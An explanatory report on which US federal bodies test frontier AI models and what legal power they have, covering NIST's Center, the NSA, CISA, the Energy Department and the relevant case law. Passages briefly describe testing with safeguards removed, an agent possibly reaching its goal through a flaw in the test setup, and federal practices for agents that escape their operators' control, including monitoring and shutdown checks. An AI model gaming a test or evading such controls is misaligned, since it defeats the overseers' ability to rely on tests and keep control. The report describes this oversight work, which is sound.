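# The legal authority of US federal agencies to evaluate frontier AI models

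## Which federal bodies evaluate AI models

The United States government tests some of the world's most capable AI models, often before their developers release them. Most of this work falls to a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement standards. The center dates from 2023 and has been renamed twice. No act of Congress established it, and it cannot require developers to hand over their models. Other agencies have legal powers that affect AI companies, for instance over exports and federal purchasing, but most do little testing themselves.

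Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Examples have included successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

### What an evaluation is, and why it might come before release

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. To test whether a model can carry out a network attack, for example, evaluators build an isolated imitation of a company's computer network, with several machines, some planted weaknesses and a valuable file on the innermost machine. They give the model a command line and tell it to fetch the file. Then they record how many steps it completes without help, such as finding the machines, breaking into the first, stealing a password and moving on to the next. They repeat the run many times, because a model rarely acts the same way twice,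 and compare the results with those of earlier models or human specialists.

A model with its safeguards on may refuse a task, and the refusal doesn't show whether it could have done the task. Developers therefore frequently give the Center versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. By May 2026 the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Evaluators test the safeguards separately, by leaving them on and trying to get past them.

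Scoring AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps without human prompting) is difficult because an agent can reach the right result and still make a serious mistake on the way. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. In the network test, a model might reach the file through a fault in the test setup without attacking anything, and only the full record of its steps would show this.

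Mythos, an Anthropic model, gave a concrete example of the case for testing before release in the spring of 2026. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) said Anthropic held the model back because it was so good at finding security flaws, and cited US press reports that the National Security Agency had obtained access and was testing it. Defenders can use that skill as well as attackers can, but they need time to fix the flaws. Repairs can also go wrong. Later that year, according to the Hindustan Times's *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, patches for flaws that AI had identified led to outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies. If the government knows early what a model can find, it can at least plan the repairs.

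Release can also be irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download them and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The Center assessed that model, but once weights are public, an assessment can only be used to warn people.

Companies can hire outside evaluators, so it remains unsettled whether the government needs to do the testing itself. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. Part of the case for government testing is that a company can limit a hired evaluator's access or end the arrangement, but the Center also depends on the developer's consent. The Center's clearer advantage is that it can draw on classified knowledge of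 weapons and foreign threats, which a private firm mostly cannot.

### Statute, presidential direction and money

An agency's ability to act has three sources. The first is statute, an act of Congress that gives an agency or official a power or a duty. Congress founded NIST in 1901, and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added a section on AI to NIST's governing law. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* lists that section among the act's provisions. The section gives NIST a legal basis for work on AI in general, but it does not create the Center.

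Presidents usually direct agencies through executive orders, which instruct them how to use powers they already have. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with the standard invocation of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States." Such an order can set agencies to work quickly. The Federal Register (2026) text, for example, gives one interagency committee 30 days to act on the defense of national security systems. But an order cannot create a power over private companies without a basis in the Constitution or a statute, and a later president can revoke it.

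An agency with clear legal authority still needs money from Congress to hire staff to test models. The Center runs on about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. Apart from that funding, it depends almost entirely on decisions by presidents and commerce secretaries.

### The Center from 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. At a summit in Britain a few days later, the United States and the United Kingdom each launched an AI safety institute, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The Commerce Department put the American institute inside NIST. The order had assigned NIST work on guidelines and testing but had not named an institute.

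Under Biden, what was then the US AI Safety Institute tested new models with the companies that made them. Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that both parties thought it important. The institute also drafted guidance for developers and ran joint tests with its British counterpart. A consortium of companies, universities and other organizations was set up alongside it in 2024. The consortium began with about 200 industry partners and grew to about 280 members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

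The Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order (The National, 2026), and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January and told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later attributed the revocation to this second order. The institute lost the policy it had been set up to serve, but it survived because the Commerce Department had created it and did not abolish it. Axios reported that the institute had no place at that year's AI summit in Paris and narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting body.

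On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety." In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that the Center would free innovators from them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the core mission had survived under another name, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That seems right about testing, since the Center kept its voluntary work with developers, although the rhetoric and the prominence of foreign competitors had changed.

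The next month, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations with no legal force of its own. The plan still gave the Center a recognized place in the administration's policy, mainly by recommending that it lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It also recommended that the consortium work on a measurement science for AI, and that NIST and the Center help build AI into how organizations respond to security incidents. In response, NIST renegotiated its testing agreements with developers to fit the plan, relaunched the consortium, and held a workshop on AI incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the workshop, which had more than 400 participants.

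The third name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), follows Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." NIST had retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence* by 30 September. The Center's new name appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* on 12 October, so the Center was most likely renamed between those dates.

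According to the same CNA report, the administration was planning to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the Center's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. It also reported that the Center had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular AI systems. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others expect closeness to the president to bring the Center more influence and perhaps more funding. The Center's legal position prevents neither outcome, since no statute specifies whom it reports to or requires it to publish.

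### The mission of 2025 and the current one

NIST's website for the Center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six tasks in the same order as Lutnick's June 2025 statement.

| Task | June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST units | Work with NIST units and "NIST staff"; no mention of the laboratory |
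| Dangerous capabilities | Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Same |
| International comparison | Assess US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of competition | Same |
| Security of adversaries' systems | Look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign foreign influence | Same |
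| Coordination | Develop methods and run evaluations with the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Same |
| Representation abroad | Resist burdensome foreign regulation of US technology; work with the laboratory on US dominance of AI standards | Same, with "NIST staff" in place of the laboratory |

Apart from the swap of "SI" for "AI," the only visible edit is the removal of the reference to the Information Technology Laboratory, NIST's computing division, which may just be tidying. The unchanged text is more relevant to the Center's authority. The agreements and standards are still voluntary, and no task involves approving a model or blocking its release.

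The Center's work has expanded somewhat beyond its stated mission. The mission refers to unclassified evaluations, but the agreements Edwards described also support testing in classified settings, with help from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. The three risks named in the mission do not include AI agents that escape their operators' control, although the words "such as" allow for them. On 16 October 2026 the Center and two partner agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with such agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices distinguish a "control incident", in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target.

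### The other bodies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), like the Center, is part of the Commerce Department. It administers export controls, which determine what goods, software and technology need a license before they go abroad. BIS is a regulator, not a testing laboratory, but it can restrict what a company does with a model. In June 2026 the department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, according to the Financial Express's *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

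The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It therefore has both an offensive and a defensive interest in AI models, and it can test them in secret. Its AI security center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, was one of the Center's two partners on the October practices.

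The other partner was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security. CISA helps civilian agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, defend their networks. It deals more with the consequences of a model's abilities than with measuring them.

The Department of Energy owns the national laboratories and some of the world's most powerful computers. It is to build an AI platform for scientific research under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The department's most distinctive part for evaluation is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Judging whether a model's answer about nuclear weapon design is correct requires classified knowledge that few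 people outside that agency and its laboratories have. The Center's list of example risks does not include nuclear weapons.

In November 2026, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* lists the office's programs, including the Maven Smart System and GenAI.mil, a hub that gives the military access to generative AI models. The office is mainly a user of AI, so its main concern is whether a model suits military work.

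A new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, sits above all of these. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. According to the Hindustan Times's *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, it reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the Center.

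## How to tell whether an agency has a power over AI models

Announcements about AI policy often don't distinguish between what an agency does, what the president has told it to do, and what the law lets it do to a company. The text of the statutes usually separates these, and much of it is readable without legal training. A licensing rule, which would forbid developers to release a frontier model until a federal agency had approved it, is a useful test case. Anyone who thinks an agency could issue such a rule without new legislation should be able to defend that claim at each of five steps.

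1. Find the statute. An agency that relies on a power normally cites it, and the citation leads to the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. Strategies, mission statements and press releases don't confer power.
2. Read whom the statute binds and what its verbs do. "The agency shall" puts a duty on the agency, and "the agency may" gives it permission. Neither puts a duty on a company. For that, the text needs words that reach private parties, such as "no person shall," and normally some means of enforcement, such as a fine or a subpoena.
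3. Check who received the power. Congress usually gives it to a named official, often a cabinet secretary, who can generally pass it down inside the department. Another agency can't simply borrow it.
4. Check that Congress has provided money for the purpose and has not forbidden the agency to spend it that way.
5. Test the claim against the limits that courts have set on presidents and agencies.

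Presidents' lawyers write some of these checks into executive orders. President Biden's 2023 order told agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump's renaming order of September 2026 adds "subject to the availability of appropriations" (full text in the Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Without a specific statute, such phrases do not show that an agency has power over companies.

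### NIST and the Center

Section 22A of the NIST Act (15 U.S.C. 278h-1) sets out NIST's AI duties. Several phrases in it support evaluations of AI models.

| Provision | What it provides | Use for evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | NIST "shall" advance standards, guidelines and associated methods for AI | A duty to work on methods, but not to test any given model |
| (b)(1)(D) and (E) | The director "may" support measurement research on safety and robustness, and on "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks" | Designing tests, including attacks on a model's safeguards |
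| (b)(1)(I) | The director "may" add other areas that he or she deems critical to trustworthy AI | New subjects, such as agents that escape their operators' control |
| (b)(5) | The director "may" make contracts and cooperative research arrangements | Agreements with developers who are willing to sign |
| (c) | The director "shall work to develop" a voluntary framework for managing risk | Published guidance on how to assess AI systems |
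| (g) | The director "may" establish testbeds, including virtual ones, to study failures and attacks | Building simulated computer networks for tests |

These phrases cover most of what the Center does, with one small gap. In section 22A, Congress mostly directs NIST to support research into how to test AI systems, and it doesn't direct NIST to test a particular company's model. But NIST's general functions, in 15 U.S.C. 272, authorize the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to "take all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish the purposes of NIST's governing chapter. Those purposes include helping industry with measurement and test methods, so NIST can surely test a model that its owner hands over.

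However, neither provision overrides an owner's refusal. Developers have no duty to submit a model, officials cannot demand weights or test results, and there are no penalties and no procedure for blocking a release. In section 22A, the word "voluntary" appears six times and the verb "require" appears once, in a clause that bars NIST's risk framework from requiring the use of specific technology products.

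Congress was even more explicit in 2014, when it amended section 272 to have NIST develop voluntary cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure. It barred federal and state agencies from regulating companies with the information they share with NIST for that work. The bar doesn't cover AI evaluations, but it is consistent with NIST's usual role as a non-regulator, which is part of why companies cooperate with it.

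A voluntary standard can still gain legal force from another law. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how state legislatures increasingly point developers to NIST's risk framework in their own AI laws. The obligation then comes from the state's statute, and NIST gains no power to enforce it.

Section 22A gives power to NIST and its director, and section 272 gives power to the Secretary of Commerce. Neither section mentions the Center, so its staff work with authority that those officials have delegated and could take back. If senior Center officials move to the White House, as is reportedly planned, they could take their expertise with them, but NIST's statutory powers would stay with the secretary and the director.

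An agency can keep a power after its funding authorization expires. Section 22A authorized $64 million for fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million for 2025, and lists no sum for later years. The lapse doesn't repeal the rest of the section. Congress can still fund work whose authorization has expired, and often does, although members can then object more easily.

Courts are unlikely to block consensual testing, because a developer that agreed to an evaluation would struggle to show that the agreement injured it. A licensing rule would bind developers without their consent, and NIST has no statutory text to support one.

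### CISA, the Energy Department and the NSA

CISA's power to issue orders is easy to overestimate because the orders are directed at federal agencies. Under 44 U.S.C. 3553, the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, can issue binding operational directives, which a neighboring section defines as compulsory directions "to an agency" for protecting federal information and systems. In practice they bind civilian agencies, because Congress excluded national security systems and left military and intelligence systems to other officials.

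Such a directive can still hurt a company. In September 2017 the department told agencies to find any products from the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky on their systems and to begin removing them after 90 days. Kaspersky lost its federal civilian customers but remained free to sell to everyone else. CISA could probably have agencies disconnect a dangerous AI model in the same way, but it could not order the developer to withdraw the model from the market.

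The Energy Department has the strongest power over private parties of the four bodies, though on a single subject. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" to include all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data. Under 42 U.S.C. 2274 it is a crime for anyone to communicate such data with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that it will be used for that purpose. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. (The act still gives many of these powers to the Atomic Energy Commission, which no longer exists. Congress passed the weapons functions on to the Energy Department in the 1970s, so here a reader has to follow the delegation through later statutes.)

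In 1979 the government sought an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication in March, but the government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed similar information. The case shows that the act might reach even work based on unclassified sources, and that an injunction achieves little once the information is public.

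A model that could produce a workable nuclear weapon design might well fall under the Atomic Energy Act, though no court appears to have decided whether model weights can contain Restricted Data. Even if they can, the government would have a case against communicating that data, but not a general right to inspect models. The act lets the Department of Energy issue regulations to protect Restricted Data that people receive through an "activity authorized" under it, but training a commercial chatbot is not such an activity.

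The NSA's role covers national security systems, which are the government's classified networks and other systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons. A 1990 presidential directive made the NSA's director the national manager for these systems, and a 2022 memorandum added the power to issue binding directives to the agencies that run them. The NSA can therefore help decide what goes onto a classified network, but this role gives it no authority over a model that a company sells to the public.

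Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gives the NSA a larger part in evaluation. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the agency is to use a secret benchmark to decide which new models count as frontier models. Developers take part voluntarily. Like the Center, the NSA began without a founding statute. President Harry Truman established it by memorandum in 1952, and Congress recognized it in later laws.

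### Presidential power and major questions

If a president ordered developers to obtain permits without authorization from Congress, the precedent would be *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, President Truman feared that a strike would disrupt supplies for the Korean War, so he told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power.

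Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence. Jackson wrote that a president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's expressed or implied will. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing seizures in labor disputes and decided against it, which counted against Truman.

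Developers would make the same argument about AI. They would say that Congress addressed AI testing in section 22A and chose voluntary terms. The government could answer that section 22A is about standards, so Congress has been silent on whether a company may release a model. That's a fair point, but it would still leave the president's authority uncertain, and Truman lost his case even though the country was at war.

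The administration would more likely have an agency issue the rule under an existing statute. The rule would then face the major questions doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) describes the doctrine as requiring "clear congressional authorization" when an agency takes action of extraordinary breadth or economic and political significance. Judges are especially wary when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old statute.

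*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) is the leading case. The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction." In 2015 the agency read this phrase to include shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. Its earlier rules had mostly aimed to make individual plants run more cleanly. The Court held 6–3 that Congress had not clearly given the agency the power to restructure the industry in this way.

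A licensing rule under NIST's general functions would look worse than the EPA's rule. The EPA clearly had authority to regulate power plants, while NIST has spent more than a century on measurement and has no program regulating AI developers that it could expand. Reading "necessary and appropriate" to authorize a permit system for one of the country's most closely watched industries is close to what the doctrine exists to prevent. A more modest rule, such as a reporting form under a statute that already requires reports, would raise less suspicion.

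### Agency readings and emergency powers

Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may give weight to an agency's experience. The National Marine Fisheries Service, a Commerce Department agency, had read fisheries law as letting it make the owners of herring boats pay for the observers it placed on board. The Court sent the case back without deciding who should pay.

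After *Loper Bright*, the Commerce Department could defend a licensing rule under the NIST Act only by persuading a court that its reading of the Act was the best one, not merely a reasonable one. The decision still allows for discretion that Congress has given to an official. For example, section 22A lets NIST's director choose further areas of research, and a court would probably respect that choice. But discretion over what NIST studies is very different from discretion over which products a company may release.

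A president might instead declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president control certain transactions when a threat comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits to impose tariffs under IEEPA, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck the tariffs down in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026.

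The Court held 6–3 that the act's power to "regulate … importation" does not include a power to impose tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority relied on the ordinary meaning of "regulate" and on the words around it. The government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. None of the clause's eight other verbs, which include "investigate," "block" and "prohibit," refers to raising revenue.

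A license isn't a tax, so this holding doesn't settle whether IEEPA authorizes a licensing rule. If anything, it slightly supports one, because the dictionary definition that the majority used included "to direct by rule or restriction," and a permit requirement easily fits that definition. The greater difficulty is that the government would have to show both a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. A president could plausibly use IEEPA to restrict dealings between an AI developer and a foreign adversary, but it is much harder to see how the act would cover an American company's release of a model to American customers.

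The justices in the majority also disagreed about the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined those sections, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Roberts thought the doctrine also applied to emergency and foreign-affairs powers. He also thought courts should be skeptical when presidents use alleged emergencies to take over powers reserved for Congress, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented because he found the authorization clear enough.

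The major questions doctrine does not seem to be dying, although the law firm Hunton's *Special Analysis* concludes that the justices splintered even over whether it exists. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four opinions that embrace the doctrine, though in different ways, and the six justices of the *West Virginia* majority were all still on the Court in February 2026. An ordinary domestic licensing rule would very likely face the doctrine at full strength. It is unsettled whether a rule issued under emergency or foreign-affairs powers would too, since Roberts had only three votes on that point.

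### The best case for a broad reading

A government lawyer defending mandatory controls would rely on a statute that already binds private parties, such as the Defense Production Act or export law, rather than on NIST's statute. The lawyer would start by pointing out that Congress writes broad statutes on purpose because it can't foresee every technology. Courts sometimes apply the terms of old statutes to new products. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by 7–2, a rule that treats some kits for assembling guns at home as firearms under a 1968 law, so their sellers need licenses. But the 1968 law already licensed gun dealers, and the agency only had to show that a kit could count as a gun. No federal statute has a licensing system for software that could be extended to AI models in the same way.

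The lawyer would also cite *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), in which the Court let the president charge license fees on imported oil under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, although the clause that grants the power only lets him "adjust" imports. The 2026 majority did not overrule that decision. It distinguished section 232 partly because another subsection mentions a "duty or other import restriction," and partly because the section lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary," as the Congressional Research Service notes. In section 232, Congress gave the president power over other people's goods and then let him choose the means. NIST's "all actions necessary and appropriate" may sound similar, but NIST has no comparable power over other people's models.

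*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is more promising for a president facing a real emergency. The Court found that no text in IEEPA authorized the president to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, but it upheld the suspension because the act and related laws showed that Congress accepted broad executive action in such matters. A court might reason the same way if an AI system were causing serious harm across borders, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess a president during a crisis. Kavanaugh also argued in a 2025 concurrence that the major questions doctrine should not apply in national security and foreign policy cases. But the 2026 majority called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow."

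Together these cases provide a reasonable argument for a targeted measure under a statute that already covers the transaction, such as a temporary restriction on a particular model after evidence of a foreign threat. They are weak support for permanent licensing of all frontier models, because the more a rule resembles a new regulatory system, the more a court will question why Congress never created one.

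A company's compliance with a demand is poor evidence that the agency had the power to make it. Courts decide only the cases that someone brings, and a developer that sells to the government, or needs its goodwill on other matters, may prefer to comply. A demand with a weak legal basis may therefore go unchallenged for a while.

### What the renaming order could not change

Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which led to the Center's third name, illustrates the difference between directing the executive branch and changing the law. The new wording applies to correspondence, websites, reports and other "non-statutory documents," to the maximum extent the law permits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute, imposes no obligation on private parties and has no penalty. Agencies don't have to rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or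 grants.

The order defines "super intelligence" as whatever 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) defines as "artificial intelligence." That definition covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. In Business Today's paraphrase, the systems take in data about an environment, build models from it by automated analysis and use those models to arrive at options. An ordinary program for screening loan applications could qualify, so in federal usage "super intelligence" now covers many systems that are not superintelligent in the usual sense. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* likewise concludes that the order changes the government's terminology but not the scope of existing law.

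Trump later promised, in a post on 27 October, to ban the old term "in all relevant documents, and everything else," as IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) reported. In late November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, would soon make the new term mandatory. The five steps can be used to test this claim. The commission has a statutory power to define terms, and it regulates companies directly. But a binding requirement could face a First Amendment challenge for compelling speech, and it would probably need a formal rulemaking with an analysis of costs and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The president's post included neither the rulemaking nor the analysis.

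The order could lead to a change in the law, because it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislative language for a federal definition of "super intelligence," with any matching amendments to existing statutes. The deadline was 28 November 2026. By early December there was no public report that he had delivered the proposal, though he may have done so privately, since the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

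Only Congress can enact a new definition, and how it does so could affect NIST's authority. The definition in the U.S. Code expressly applies to the chapter on the national AI initiative. Section 22A is in a different chapter and has no definition of its own, but the same act of Congress created both, so a court would probably read the term the same way in each. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" throughout with a narrower term for the most capable systems, some of NIST's work on ordinary AI could lose its clearest legal basis. A broader term might let NIST study more, but NIST still could not demand a model unless Congress also changed the verbs that define what NIST may do.

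## Obtaining a model by agreement with its developer

NIST cannot require developers to provide a model, so the Center has to ask for one. By May 2026 it had announced testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to sign agreements, in August 2024. Each signed a memorandum of understanding that provided for the Center to receive its major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Center and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks. NIST presented the memoranda as building on President Biden's 2023 order and on voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to his administration. The memoranda remained in effect after President Trump revoked the order less than five months later.

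Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with similar agreements on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists their terms as evaluations before release, assessments afterwards, and joint research. NIST also mentioned "previously announced partnerships" that it had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* identifies these as earlier deals with the same three companies. NIST probably meant its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, because Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that those two are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs."

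### The legal instrument

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do and usually cannot be enforced in court. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding. NIST can sign a memorandum under its general powers to work with industry, without a special statute.

The main alternative is a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, under 15 U.S.C. 3710a. Congress created CRADAs in 1986 so that federal laboratories could do research with companies. Both the laboratory and the company can contribute staff, equipment and services, but only the company can contribute money. Unlike a memorandum, a CRADA is subject to statutory rules on inventions and confidentiality.

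The Center uses both CRADAs and memoranda. NIST's list of news from early June 2026 includes a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. The Center also has a collaborative research agreement with the data company Scale AI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

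The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are memoranda. NIST called its documents with the other three developers "agreements" and cited no statute, so they could be memoranda, CRADAs or some combination. None of the five texts appears to be public, so outsiders can't check how early a developer has to provide a model, whether it can veto publication, or how much notice it must give before withdrawing.

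### How an evaluation proceeds

The Center usually doesn't need a copy of an American company's model. For one comparison, it used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their cloud services, much as a paying customer would, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The developer keeps the weights and can cut off access at any time. The Center tested the Chinese models in the same report by downloading their published weights and running them on cloud servers it controlled, so their developers could not block the testing.

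Next, the developer and the Center agree on which safeguards to turn off. Some are separate from the model, such as a program that scans prompts and answers for signs of a weapons project, and a developer can turn these off for a single user. Others are refusals the model learned in training, and removing them requires altering the model or supplying a different version. In the GLM-5.2 comparison, the American models ran without the external safeguards but with their trained refusals intact, so their scores may understate their ability. For other evaluations, developers may have removed the trained refusals too.

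A capable model with few safeguards is dangerous to test. The voluntary practices that the Center, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are meant partly for such tests. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices advise testers to give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network traffic to a short list of approved destinations, and watch for any way it could copy model weights. They also advise checking that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent after an incident.

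Some tests have to take place in classified settings because the questions are secret. Evaluators can't type an unpublished flaw in a military system, or a detail of a weapon design, into a company's ordinary cloud service. The model has to be installed in a secure facility, which requires much more from the developer than opening an account. Nextgov/FCW reported that the three companies' models "will be tested in classified environments," but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. NIST hasn't disclosed how often it happens.

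The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce helps the Center. The Commerce Department announced the group in November 2024. The Center chairs it, and its members come from the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. They know what a real attack or weapons program requires. NIST says that evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests and that they regularly give feedback through the Taskforce. The Taskforce has no power of its own over developers, and its advice reaches them only through the agreements.

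The Center then tells the developer what it found. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of security improvements that followed from the Center's research with UK AISI. This is the best public evidence that the feedback changes products, though all of it comes from parties with an interest in making the partnership look useful. The companies chose to make the improvements, and a developer that disagreed with a finding could have released its model unchanged.

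Publication comes last, if it comes at all.

### What keeps a developer's secrets

A developer that lets the government test an unreleased model may reveal when it plans to launch, how its safeguards work and where they fail. Competitors and journalists could seek this information under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone the right to request federal agency records.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person," which includes a company. The leading case is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a newspaper had asked how much each store in the country received in food stamp payments. The Supreme Court let the government withhold the figures, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps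 it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Information that a developer keeps private and shares under a testing agreement that promises confidentiality would easily meet this standard.

An exemption under the Freedom of Information Act permits an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets or other confidential business information without legal authority. The penalty is a fine or up to a year in prison, and the employee loses the job. A 1987 executive order generally requires an agency to warn a company before releasing its confidential material. The company can object and, since *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), can ask a court to review a decision to release it.

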